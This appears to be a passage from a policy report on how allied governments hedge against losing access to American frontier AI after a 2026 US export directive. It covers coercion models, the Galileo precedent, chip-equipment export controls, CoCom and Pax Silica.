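Unlike China, which wants to stop depending on American AI chips altogether, an allied government usually wants to keep buying American AI but also to be safe if the supply stops. Its decision about a backup depends partly on the price, but also on how the backup would change what the supplier can demand. If the government would be leaving a system it shares with other countries, it also has to consider that the system would become less useful to them.

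*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models this situation. Its main example is finance, where one country's payment services dominate the world, but the reasoning applies to any product that gets better or cheaper with scale.

### How scale gives a supplier power

In the model, a bank can use a payment service from the dominant state or one from its own country. The dominant state's service works better the more banks around the world use it, while each home service benefits only from domestic users. Sharing one service makes every bank more productive but leaves the home services small and low in quality.

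Governments first decide how much to subsidise the home service and whether to tax or ban the foreign one. The dominant state then tells each foreign bank to meet a demand or lose access. The demand may be for money or a political concession, such as dropping a customer in a third country.

Let V be the bank's profit with access, V° its profit without access, and T the cost of meeting the demand. The bank agrees only if

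V − T ≥ V°.

The dominant state can therefore demand at most V − V°, and this gap is its power over the bank. It can widen the gap by improving its own service, which raises V, or by weakening the alternatives, which lowers V°. In the model it does both, for example by requiring foreign banks to use their home service less.

A bank that gives in ignores the effect on other banks in its country, whose domestic payment service gets worse as fewer banks use it. This gives the government a reason to step in, and it has to act in advance because nobody can build a payment system in the weeks after a cut-off. However, the best anti-coercion policy in the model is to do nothing if there are no economies of scale or effects on prices.

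Frontier AI has strong economies of scale too. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and that the fifty top-ranked models all come from these two countries.

### Why allies insure too much

An example with invented numbers shows what happens when many countries face this choice. Ten allied countries share a system that is worth 100 a year to each. If one leaves, the system is worth 3 less to each of the others. A country that relies on the shared system neglects its own, which is then worth 40, while a country that bans the shared system and develops its own gets 60.

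| Situation | Each country keeps | Dominant state collects |
|---|---|---|
| All share, with no demands | 100 | 0 |
| All share, with the largest possible demands | 40 | 600 |
| Each country relies on its own system | 60 | 0 |
| All share, with demands capped at 20 | 80 | 200 |

If the dominant state can demand as much as it likes, it takes 60 from each country and leaves 40. Every government expects this, so each builds its own system and gets 60 instead of 40. They are all worse off than if they had shared a system without coercion, and the dominant state collects nothing.

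The dominant state does better if it can bind itself to demand no more than 20. Each country then keeps 80, which is more than the 60 it would get alone, so all ten stay. Clayton and colleagues similarly prove that a dominant state gains by committing to take a small enough share of what its customers earn. They see international organisations such as the World Trade Organization as one way to make this commitment.

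A low cap also protects the system against a chain of departures. With a cap of 20, the system survives if six countries leave for reasons of their own, because the remaining four still get 62 each. If a seventh leaves, the last three get only 59 each, so they leave too. With a cap of 39, a single departure would start the collapse.

Each government insures too much against losing access because it ignores how leaving the shared service harms other countries. In the model, a planner acting for the whole world would subsidise both the shared service and the home services. The subsidy would be ξ/(1 + ξ) of the price, where ξ measures how strongly wider use raises productivity. If ξ is 0.25, the subsidy is 20%. Governments that act separately subsidise only their home service, and if they expect coercion, they also ban the shared one.

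Complete separation is an extreme result of assuming that the dominant state takes everything it can. In the more general version of the model, countries move only part of the way towards their own systems. The model also has only one dominant state, whereas two states dominate AI, and a second supplier gives customers an alternative they don't have to build.

The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models differs from the threats in the model because Washington demanded nothing from its allies in return for access. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a closer match because, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, it accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China as part of an AI partnership with the United States. The directive showed other governments how quickly they could lose access if Washington made similar demands of them.

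The US government has also not accepted the kind of binding limits that the model supports, and it kept the right to reimpose the June controls. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies for those who lose access. A statute would be more reliable than a promise from one administration, because the next president could not repeal it without Congress.

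### Why a small alternative buys a lot of security

A supplier's power rises steeply as it approaches full control of a product. Let ω be the share of a country's foreign supply that the dominant state controls, and let σ measure how easily buyers can replace one foreign supplier with another. If the dominant state withdraws, the cost of using foreign supply is multiplied by

(1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)).

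For financial services, Clayton and colleagues set σ at 1.78, which means suppliers are hard to replace. The table below applies their formulas to a hypothetical country that spends 5% of its input budget on financial services and buys a fifth of them abroad. The last column allows for firms switching to domestic services.

| Share of foreign supply withdrawn | Cost of foreign services multiplied by | Firms' loss of profit |
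|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 3.6% |
| 80% | 7.9 | 8.6% |
| 90% | 19 | 12.6% |
| 99% | about 370 | 26% |

When the dominant state's share falls from 99% to 90%, the damage it can do falls by half. A further fall to 80% removes almost another third. The new supplier gains very little power, because a supplier with a 10% share can cost the country's firms only 0.5% of their profits. A government can therefore gain a lot of security by moving a small part of its spending, if it chooses products that one supplier almost completely controls.

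Even a poor alternative can reduce the harm from losing access. An earlier version of *A theory of economic coercion and fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2024) gives the example of SPFS, the financial messaging system that Russia developed after the 2014 sanctions. SPFS may have limited the damage when some Russian banks later lost access to SWIFT, the main international system.

In AI, the dominant supplier's share depends on the task. The United States is far from fully controlling the supply of models for everyday use, since Chinese models have a large share of usage on OpenRouter. But even the best open-weight model was well behind the American ones at finding software vulnerabilities. An allied government that spreads its office work across several suppliers would therefore gain little security if its cyber-defence agency still relied on one American model.

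### Did Europe duplicate GPS?

Allies will sometimes pay to duplicate a friendly state's system, as the European Union did with its satellite navigation system, Galileo. The American system, GPS, was free and worked well. In May 2000, the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal, which removed the most obvious complaint. The EU still approved money for Galileo's development in March 2002, despite objections from the Pentagon.

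In 2004, the United States and the EU agreed to make the civilian signals of GPS compatible with those of Galileo, the EU's own satellite navigation system. A plan for private investors to share Galileo's cost collapsed in 2007, and the cost fell to European taxpayers. Galileo began service in December 2016, more than fourteen years after the EU approved the development money.

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that even allies will build their own version of a system if they can't fully trust the owner's assurances. Galileo, Europe's alternative to GPS, supports this conclusion, although European governments also wanted work for their space industries. They continued the project even after the United States stopped deliberately degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000.

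However, Galileo did not cause the harmful fragmentation described in the model. A phone can use GPS and Galileo together, and often gets a more accurate position by doing so. When Galileo failed for almost a week in July 2019, phones kept working with GPS. GPS works equally well however many people use it, so Americans lost nothing when Europeans gained another signal. AI developers would lose more from foreign alternatives, because they need revenue from many customers to pay for their next AI model.

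A satellite also stays useful for more than a decade, whereas an AI model can fall behind within months. Europe could take its time with Galileo because GPS kept working and the technology changed slowly. A European AI laboratory that took fourteen years to produce its first model would be far too late.

A shared system can also exclude a former partner. When Britain left the EU, it lost full access to Galileo's encrypted signal for governments. It set aside £92 million to study a system of its own, then dropped the plan in 2020.

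### What governments said and did after June 2026

European leaders responded quickly to the directive, but at first only with statements. Two days after it took effect, the European Commission said that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight. Austria asked the EU to consider hosting Anthropic (Stanciuc, *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe*, 2026).

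The EU's first concrete gain was access to Anthropic's most powerful model. It had that access by 10 September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). This took about three months, much less time than any new laboratory would need. But the access depends on an American company and its government, so the EU is still exposed to another order like the one in June.

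On 2 December, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission. They plan to combine public computing power with private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French president's office (Élysée, *L'Europe lance EFAI*, 2026). The initiative was a bigger step than the statements in June, but the laboratory still had to be built.

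Mistral, Airbus, BMW and five other European groups also pledged the same day to speed up AI development, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups join forces at Paris Tech Creators summit* (2026). Their projects could generate up to an estimated €150 billion a year, but that figure is not investment. A day later, Macron was still calling for Europe to invest faster, according to Euronews' *Macron urges Europe to accelerate AI investment* (2026).

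Most of the public money dates from before the directive.

| Programme | Announced | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's computing strategy | 2024 | Up to C$2 billion for domestic computing power |
| EU InvestAI | 2025 | A target of €200 billion in public and private money, with four or five very large data centres |
| UK public computing | 2025 | £2 billion to expand capacity twentyfold by 2030 |
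| South Korea's national models | 2025 | State support for competing teams of Korean developers |
| UK Sovereign AI Unit | Investment began April 2026 | £500 million for British AI companies |
| UK hardware plan | June 2026 | £1.1 billion, including £750 million for a supercomputer planned for 2030 |
| European Future AI Initiative | December 2026 | A shared laboratory |

The British hardware plan came out in the same month as the directive, but a government is unlikely to have prepared a plan of that size in a few days. Only the European initiative clearly came later, and its founders may have been working on it before June. To measure the directive's effect, researchers would have to compare each government's pre-June spending plans with its later budgets and count only the new money.

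Britain had achieved the most with its earlier spending. Its public AI computing capacity grew about tenfold in the year after January 2025, mainly because of Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol. A group of British firms was using it to build an open-weight national model, due in late 2026. But Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, and Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

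Before the directive, Japan was already paying for some domestic models and computing power as a fallback, while remaining part of global supply chains. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which Japan and the UAE account for more than two-thirds of disclosed investment in national AI. The index dates from April 2026, before the directive, so Japan's large share was not a reaction to it.

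Many of these programmes still rely on American suppliers. France was pursuing its own AI efforts with help from Nvidia, according to Euronews' *France carves its own path in AI race with Nvidia's help* (2026). South Korea's government and largest companies agreed in 2025 to buy more than 260,000 Nvidia chips. In the think tank's index, about 70% of projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American.

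The EU also had a law against economic coercion before June. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, allows it to impose tariffs and other trade restrictions on a country that uses trade or investment measures to force a change in European policy. The law would have been hard to use against the directive, which did not call for any change in EU policy.

### What each option costs and protects

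Governments can combine several kinds of protection. Most of the costs below come from Woodward and Rogoyski, who describe them as rough orders of magnitude.

| Option | Cost | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access guarantee | Little money, but perhaps political concessions | Sudden withdrawal of the best models | A broken promise |
| Running models at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A provider or foreign government switching off a hosted service | Supply of chips and new models |
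| Open-weight fallback | Under $10 million to adapt a model, plus the computers to run it | Recall of a model already in use | Future models that developers keep closed |
| Pooled laboratory | Billions of dollars, split between members | Dependence on foreign developers | Imported chips and disputes between members |
| National frontier model | Billions of dollars, again and again | Dependence on foreign developers | Imported chips and falling behind |
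| Mutual supply dependence | Little new spending, but high losses if used | Deliberate cut-offs, by making them costly | Retaliation |

An access guarantee is the only cheap way to keep access to the very best models, so it matters most for cyber defence. For this reason, Woodward and Rogoyski think Britain's remaining problem is mainly diplomatic. They would like allied governments to negotiate access together, as those governments do for security of supply in energy and defence.

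Running models on domestic computers protects a government's daily work, but the government needs weights it can legally keep and enough chips to run them. Moonshot recommends linking at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. A ministry that has the weights but nowhere in the country to run them would have to rent computers abroad, and another government might be able to cut off access to those too.

Open weights also carry a political risk. In July 2026, there were reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. A group representing 179 founders and member companies asked the administration to keep these models available to American developers. If Washington restricted them and pressed its allies to do the same, an allied country could lose both its American models and its Chinese fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store weights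 themselves and to practise switching to them.

The cost of training a model to an older level of ability falls quickly. Better training methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over three years, that cuts the computing power needed to about one twenty-third, so a model that cost $50 million in computing to train in 2023 would cost about $2 million in 2026, even without cheaper chips. Such a model can sort security logs, review code and decide which software flaws to fix first, but it would be a weak defence against an attacker with a frontier model.

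Keeping up with the frontier is harder, because each new generation of models costs more to train. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion, and forecasts for late 2027 put the cost of a frontier model at $1–3 billion. If seven countries split the cost of a $4 billion cluster and a $2 billion model equally, each would pay about $860 million. But training costs have grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the successor to the $2 billion model would cost $11.5 billion two years later. Growth may slow as power and money run short, but the countries would still have to agree on new funding every year or two.

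Even the largest data centres planned in Europe are small by American standards. Those planned by the EU would each have about 100,000 chips, while Colossus 2, the data centre of the American developer SpaceXAI, has about 550,000. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry.

Unlike the other options, mutual supply dependence aims to deter a cut-off. The United States needs chip-printing machines from the Dutch company ASML and chips from Taiwan's TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. In finance, too, Clayton and colleagues find that the United States has much more power together with its allies than alone. The payment-messaging network SWIFT, for example, is a Belgian cooperative.

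Allies would find this power hard to use. If the Dutch government stopped ASML's exports to TSMC, every buyer of advanced chips would eventually suffer, including European companies. ASML's machines also contain important American parts, so Washington could retaliate. The threat is more believable against a long, deliberate cut-off than against an eighteen-day one. It also does nothing to prevent an order like June's, which officials wrote to address a safety problem, apparently without much thought for allies.

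Woodward and Rogoyski add that most successful attacks still exploit basic weaknesses such as old software and default passwords. They argue that a country with little money would almost certainly gain more security today by fixing those than by training a model.

### Independence or closer ties with the United States?

People who favour independence think that no American promise is reliable enough. *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026) reports the view that Britain cannot rely on its allies and should develop more of the technology itself, from funding start-ups to building a full set of AI products and infrastructure. The directive supports this argument because it initially made no exception for allies. Europe's decision to keep building Galileo after Washington had improved the GPS signal also supports it.

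Critics of AI independence doubt that it is possible. Chatham House, a London think tank, argues that no middle power can match American and Chinese spending on AI. An expensive national data centre filled with Nvidia chips may protect a country from being cut off by an American cloud company, but the country would still depend on an American chip supplier and be exposed to US export controls.

The risk of losing access gives some countries a reason to move closer to the United States. Chatham House describes the UAE's alignment with Washington as a choice made from strength. The UAE became the first international partner in Stargate, a huge American data-centre project, and secured a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus. Japan and South Korea have joined Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. A close partner may get chips and models sooner, and American firms with large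 investments in a country have a reason to lobby against cutting off its access.

In the model, closer integration raises the value of access but also increases what Washington can demand. Integration is a good bargain for partners if the United States credibly limits its demands. The UAE had money to bargain with, having reportedly invested about $148 billion in AI since early 2024. A smaller ally could end up accepting similar limits on its dealings with China for much less in return.

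Several researchers prefer cooperation among middle powers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that these countries can preserve real choice by acting together, although none can match the United States or China alone. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) recommends partnerships between countries with different strengths. These proposals address over-insurance, because ten countries that share one backup lose less scale than ten that each build their own. They also require members to trust each other, and Britain's experience with Galileo shows that this is not always safe.

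Allies that treat free Chinese models as a permanent backup could end up dependent on Beijing as well. A Chinese academic quoted in Wang's *In the age of AI sovereignty anxiety* said European technological sovereignty might be an "illusion" and urged Beijing to make its products indispensable to middle powers. Clayton and colleagues predict this kind of behaviour, in which a dominant state may sell cheaply abroad to discourage other countries from developing alternatives.

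The United States itself tries not to depend on a single AI supplier. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, a week before the directive, the president told American national-security agencies to use models from a range of suppliers and to keep control of the systems that run them. An allied government could do the same and still use American models if it paid for its own computers and kept copies of models it could run on them.

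## Do other supplier states join the restriction or fill the gap?

When the United States stops its firms from exporting to China, an allied government whose companies make similar products has to decide whether to restrict those companies too or let them take the orders. Few allies face this choice over frontier models, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese. The Netherlands and Japan face it over chipmaking machines, because their companies compete with American ones, so most of the recent evidence comes from that industry.

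### A game between two sellers

Suppose states A and B can both sell a technology that an adversary wants (all numbers are invented). If both restrict sales, the adversary goes without and each state gets 6. If both sell, each gets 3, of which 2 is profit. If only one restricts, the adversary buys from the other. The restricting state then gets 1, and the selling state gets 1 plus its profit as the sole seller. A's result comes first in each cell of the table.

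| | B restricts | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts | 6, 6 | 1, 1 + profit |
| A sells | 1 + profit, 1 | 3, 3 |

Suppose a sole seller takes over the other state's sales at the same price and so earns a profit of 4. If A restricts, B gets 5 by selling and 6 by restricting, so its best response is to join. If A sells, B gets 3 by selling and 1 by restricting, so it sells too. Each state does best when both restrict and worst when it restricts alone.

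B's decision then depends on how much it trusts A to restrict. If B thinks A will restrict with probability q, its expected payoff is 1 + 5q from restricting and 3 + 2q from selling, so B joins only if q is above two-thirds.

Now suppose the sole seller can also raise its price and earns 7. B gets 8 by selling while A restricts, more than the 6 it would get by joining the restriction. B therefore sells whether or not A restricts, and A does the same for the same reason. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each ends up with 3 when both could have had 6 by restricting. More trust doesn't help, because B gains by selling even if it is certain that A will restrict.

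The switch comes at a profit of 5, where selling alone and restricting together both bring 6.

| Sole seller's profit | B's result if it sells alone | B's best response if A restricts | B restricts if it thinks A will with a probability above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Restrict | 40% |
| 4 | 5 | Restrict | 67% |
| 4.5 | 5.5 | Restrict | 80% |
| 5 | 6 | Either | never |
| 7 | 8 | Sell | never |

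An ally that keeps selling could therefore be in either situation, and Washington would need a different response to each. If the profit is 4, Washington has to convince the ally that American firms will stay out of the market. That became harder in January 2026, when Washington decided to consider exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case. A Dutch minister asked to block sales of chipmaking machines could reasonably wonder how long the American restrictions will last. If the profit is 7, Washington has to change what the ally gains or loses.

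### What makes a seller join

One way for A to get B to join is to pay it. At a profit of 7, B gives up 2 by joining, so any payment above 2 is enough. If A would otherwise go back to selling, it gains from paying up to 3. If A has already decided to restrict whatever happens, it would otherwise restrict alone and get 1, so it would pay up to 5. Restricting first therefore weakens A's bargaining position, because B can hold out for more.

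A can also threaten B. B joins if the penalty for selling, such as tariffs or lost access to another technology, exceeds 2. A never has to carry out a threat that works, so threatening B may be less expensive than paying it. But B has to believe that A would punish an ally, which would usually hurt A too.

B may also come to fear the adversary more. If this raises the value it places on joint restriction from 6 to 9, the profit needed to make it sell alone rises from 5 to 8, so a profit of 7 is no longer enough.

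Finally, A can extend its own law to B's goods. Under the US foreign direct product rule, a company outside the United States needs an American licence to export certain goods made with American technology, even if the goods never enter the United States. The de minimis rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a set share of controlled American parts. If such rules blocked 30% of B's sales and its profit fell in proportion, from 7 to 4.9, joining would become B's best response, but only if B were about 95% sure that A would restrict. The rules also give foreign companies a reason to stop using American parts, as some European satellite makers did.

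### Who sold chipmaking machines to China?

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, provides the fullest measurement of what other sellers did after the US controls of June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. It uses monthly export figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the EU, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore and Malaysia. The figures cover 32 customs categories, including chips, the machines that make them, wafers and raw materials.

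The researchers compared exports to China of products under US controls with exports that the controls did not affect, before and after each set of rules. They allowed for changes in each exporter's total trade with each buyer and in its worldwide exports of each product. They estimated the effects separately for American exports and other countries' exports.

| Exports to China | Change after the US controls |
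|---|---|
| American chips | −21% |
| American chipmaking equipment | No statistically significant change |
| Equipment from the other exporters together | +66.2% |
| Equipment from the EU | +139% |
| Equipment from Japan | +65% |

Equipment exports from Singapore also rose. Together, the other exporters sold about $11.45 billion more a year than their average before the controls. The increase became clear after about eight months and lasted.

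The rise in allied sales does not appear to be simple backfill, because the study found no significant fall in American exports. Bonnet and colleagues suggest that China changed its import strategy because it expected tighter restrictions. A Chinese chipmaker that feared losing its American supplier had good reason to buy Dutch or Japanese machines in advance, and perhaps to stock up from every supplier. If so, the US controls increased allied sales even where American firms could still sell.

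Part of the increase might have happened without the US controls. China was spending heavily on new chip factories in these years, and the study's method cannot fully separate the effect of the controls from a rise in China's own demand for machines. The study also does not show that allied companies sold China the machines Washington most wanted to withhold, because the same customs category can include advanced machines that US rules covered and older ones that they did not.

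Chips followed a different pattern. Other countries' chip exports to China rose at first but fell below the expected level after about eight months, and Taiwan's exports of both chips and equipment declined. Bonnet and colleagues attribute Taiwan's decline to its close ties with the American chip industry. They also cite Ando and colleagues (2024), who found that Japan's exports of high-end chips to China fell significantly after the United States put Huawei on its list of restricted companies.

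These results fit the idea that US rules are most effective when foreign producers depend on US technology. But the study measures only the net effect, so it cannot show how much of Taiwan's decline came from US rules covering foreign goods and how much from Taiwanese companies' own caution.

### The Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023

The Netherlands and Japan joined the restriction in 2023, introducing controls on specific types of chipmaking equipment in agreement with Washington. Japan's controls took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September, nine and eleven months after the American controls of October 2022.

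The agreement helped solve a trust problem between the Netherlands and Japan as well as with Washington. The Dutch government had kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019, and no other country could supply them. But ASML competes with Japan's Nikon in the next most advanced type, immersion machines. The two governments restricted these at about the same time, which protected each company from losing Chinese orders to the other.

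Equipment exports rose by 28% after the US controls of October 2022 and by 74.2% after those of November 2023, even though the Dutch and Japanese controls were already in force by then. China accounted for nearly half of ASML's sales of new machines in the first half of 2024.

An ally can join the restriction and still sell more to China because the two governments restricted only the more advanced machines. The profit from being the sole seller and the security gained by withholding the product both vary by machine, so an ally can have good reason to restrict an immersion machine while selling as many older machines as China will buy. It is less clear how much of the increase in sales came from customers hurrying to secure deliveries before the rules changed.

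Early in its second term, the Trump administration sought further restrictions, negotiating with the Dutch and Japanese governments over stopping ASML and Tokyo Electron from servicing their machines in Chinese factories, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of what the Cold War export controls imply for today's. Such a ban would affect machines the companies had sold legally and would cost them revenue from existing customers.

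### What held CoCom together?

The longest test of joint restriction was the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Through it, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan limited sales of militarily useful technology to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Members met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of banned goods, which included computers, telecommunications systems and metalworking machinery. CoCom remained what members called a "gentlemen's agreement" rather than a treaty, because some governments wanted to draw little attention to their discrimination against Soviet trade.

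Fear of the Soviet Union did much to hold the members together. Most of them faced its armies in Europe, and they traded much less with it than their successors trade with China. Under a 1951 law, the United States could also end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, a serious threat to European governments still rebuilding after the war.

The members also dealt with each other for decades, which can make a joint restriction last even when the profit from breaking it is high. Suppose the sole seller's profit is 7. A state that keeps to the agreement gets 6 every year. A state that secretly sells gets 8 a year until the other state finds out and starts selling too, and 3 a year after that. If the other state finds out within a year, the first state gains nothing overall by cheating as long as it values next year's gains at 40% or more of this year's. If discovery takes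 five years, it has to value them at 83% or more. Slow detection therefore makes an agreement much harder to keep.

CoCom's most famous leak took years to discover. In 1987, American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had new propellers that made them quieter and harder for NATO to track. Investigators traced the propellers to milling machinery that Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union in breach of CoCom's rules. The Soviet Union also got banned technology through spies, smugglers and shipments via third countries.

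Pressure on allies could backfire. In 1982, after Poland's government imposed martial law, the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made under American licences for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British and French governments ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and the administration dropped the ban within months. The Europeans wanted the gas and the work, and did not believe the United States would keep up a long economic fight with its closest allies.

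CoCom's lists also tended to grow. In the 1970s, the Pentagon shifted its attention from finished products to the knowledge needed to design and make them, and drew up a list covering fifteen broad areas of technology. An influential 1976 report argued for controls on ordinary commercial computers, because using them would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology. Longer lists add products with large civilian markets and less military value. Allies lose more profit and gain less security by restricting these products, so they have more reason to sell them.

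Whether CoCom worked depends on the goal. The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival throughout, but Maurice Mountain, who had directed export controls at the US Defense Department, estimated in 1978 that the controls on electronics had helped give the United States a lead of about two to five years. Shortly afterwards, the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives more weight to the Soviet economy's inability to absorb and spread the technology it obtained. That makes CoCom's record a poor basis for optimism about China, whose companies are much better at using what they buy.

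Allies also have less reason to cooperate today. China threatens most of them less directly than the Soviet Union did, and trade with China is worth more to Europe and East Asia than to the United States. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is too loose to do what CoCom did. It has 42 members, including Russia, and names no target country. Its members share a control list, but each decides for itself what to export. The United States has therefore negotiated with smaller groups of countries.

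### Pax Silica and the letter to partners

The largest of these efforts is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and other things AI depends on. Its aims are wider than CoCom's were. Its organiser, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg, told the Hudson Institute that the United States must ensure "American-led systems are the global default". Pax Silica is therefore partly a campaign to sell American technology, and a partner with its own AI or chip industry may find that less attractive than joint protection from China.

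The State Department has offered partners money, but little by industry standards. In March 2026 it announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund and hoped to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds. By mid-November, public records did not show whether the government had spent any of it, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The full $250 million would equal about 2% of the $11.45 billion a year by which other exporters increased their equipment sales to China. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the initiative but notes that critics call it non-binding and unfocused, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

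China set up a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Twenty-nine governments signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. A month later, the United States was preparing to tell partners that it would exclude them from its coalition if they also joined China's, according to Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026).

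The US State Department drafted a letter to the 35 countries that signed a statement on AI opportunities in June. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," the department wrote in the draft. *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the letter as a loyalty test. Countries that chose the American side would get access to shared investment opportunities.

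A threat like this can change a seller's decision in the game, but its reported terms concern membership of WAICO, a Chinese organisation, not sales to China. A Dutch or Japanese company could keep selling older chipmaking machines to Chinese factories without its government joining WAICO. The letter put pressure mainly on countries that buy AI technology or supply minerals, and only one of these had joined both groups.

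That country was Kazakhstan, which had signed the Pax Silica declaration three weeks before it joined WAICO. On 22 October it was still the only one of Pax Silica's 25 signatories in WAICO, according to RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*. The other 24 were already outside WAICO before anyone reported the letter, so their absence is little evidence that the threat worked.

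Kazakhstan has reasons to want both memberships. Its two national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, its main Kazakh-language models use weights that Meta published, and China supplies other parts of its AI infrastructure. Washington has a reason not to expel Kazakhstan, because it is an important source of critical minerals. Kazakhstan needs American licences for its chips, which give the United States more leverage than exclusion from Pax Silica would. It had to delay its first supercomputer while waiting for a licence. Still, the dispute had not stopped new business by early October, when Kazakh companies signed an initial agreement for a new data centre with Firebird, an American developer that works with Nvidia.

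A smaller group of partners soon went further with the United States. On 15 November, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom joined it in signing the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed on a common way to identify sensitive technologies and called for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect them, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). They also proposed five working groups, including one on security.

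The Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026) that the Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the US-led declaration on AI supply chain security within days. Some EU members worried that Washington's rules were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to set its own technology policy. The declaration created no shared control list, which CoCom had from the start, and no binding limit on exports to China. Even if the Netherlands signed, its government would still decide which machines ASML could sell.

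## Does one state's restriction lead its rival to restrict too?

In July 2026, a month after the US directive, Chinese officials were consulting companies about limits on China's own exports, and in October they published a draft. China has none of the security ties that led the Netherlands and Japan to join the US controls on chipmaking machines. It is also the other main supplier of frontier models, and its developers stand to gain customers when Washington withholds American ones, so the obvious best response for Beijing was to let them sell as much as they could.

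US and Chinese restrictions are strategic complements only if China gains more from restricting when the United States restricts than when the United States sells freely. Nobody can observe both situations at once, so the evidence has to come from when Beijing acted and what it chose to control.

### What a rival gains and loses by restricting

A restriction can be useful because a government can trade it away. In late September 2025, the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Ten days later, China announced broad controls on rare earths and the technology for processing them. In November, China won a one-year suspension of the US rule in exchange for suspending its own controls for a year.

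A government may also share its rival's fear of misuse. A Chinese ban on models that can write attack code would do much more to keep such models from hackers if the United States had already withdrawn its own. Copying could also give China a reason to restrict access, since developers who lose access to American models have more reason to copy Chinese ones.

A US restriction makes it diplomatically easier for China to restrict access to its own frontier AI. Beijing promotes itself to developing countries as a supplier that shares its technology, so a ban would invite criticism from them, but that criticism carries less weight once Washington has done the same.

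However, a government that restricts access loses customers and influence, and it loses more of both if its rival has already withdrawn from the market. In the two-supplier example, a rival that charged for its model would lose about nine times as much by restricting access after the leader had withdrawn as it would if the leader were still in the market.

The table adds up these effects using invented numbers. State B can ban all foreign use of its models, or it can restrict only technology transfers and let foreigners keep using the models online.

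| Effect on B | Full ban, A sells | Full ban, A restricts | Narrow limit, A sells | Narrow limit, A restricts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse and copying prevented | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Bargaining power | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Criticism abroad | −3 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Lost customers and influence | −6 | −12 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | −7 | −4 | −2 | +2 |

A's restriction raises B's total for a full ban from −7 to −4. The restrictions are therefore strategic complements, but B still does better by selling than by imposing a full ban. The narrow limit loses B few customers, and A's restriction is enough to make that limit worthwhile. If B did not care about misuse or copying and could not trade its restriction for anything, A's restriction would lower B's total for a full ban from −9 to −13, and the restrictions would be strategic substitutes.

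If keeping valuable techniques at home is worth another 3 to B, the totals for the narrow limit become +1 and +5, and B restricts regardless of what A does.

### From the July consultations to the October draft

The first reports that China was considering controls came in July 2026, about a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that officials were asking companies about controls on all three. One proposal would have barred foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba or ByteDance. Another would have tightened oversight of foreign takeovers, especially of companies that develop AI agents. Entrepreneur's *China Weighs Export Curbs on Advanced AI Models and Chip Designs*, citing the Financial Times, reported that officials were weighing the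 companies' replies and had made no final decision. It was unclear whether the controls would apply to models already available abroad.

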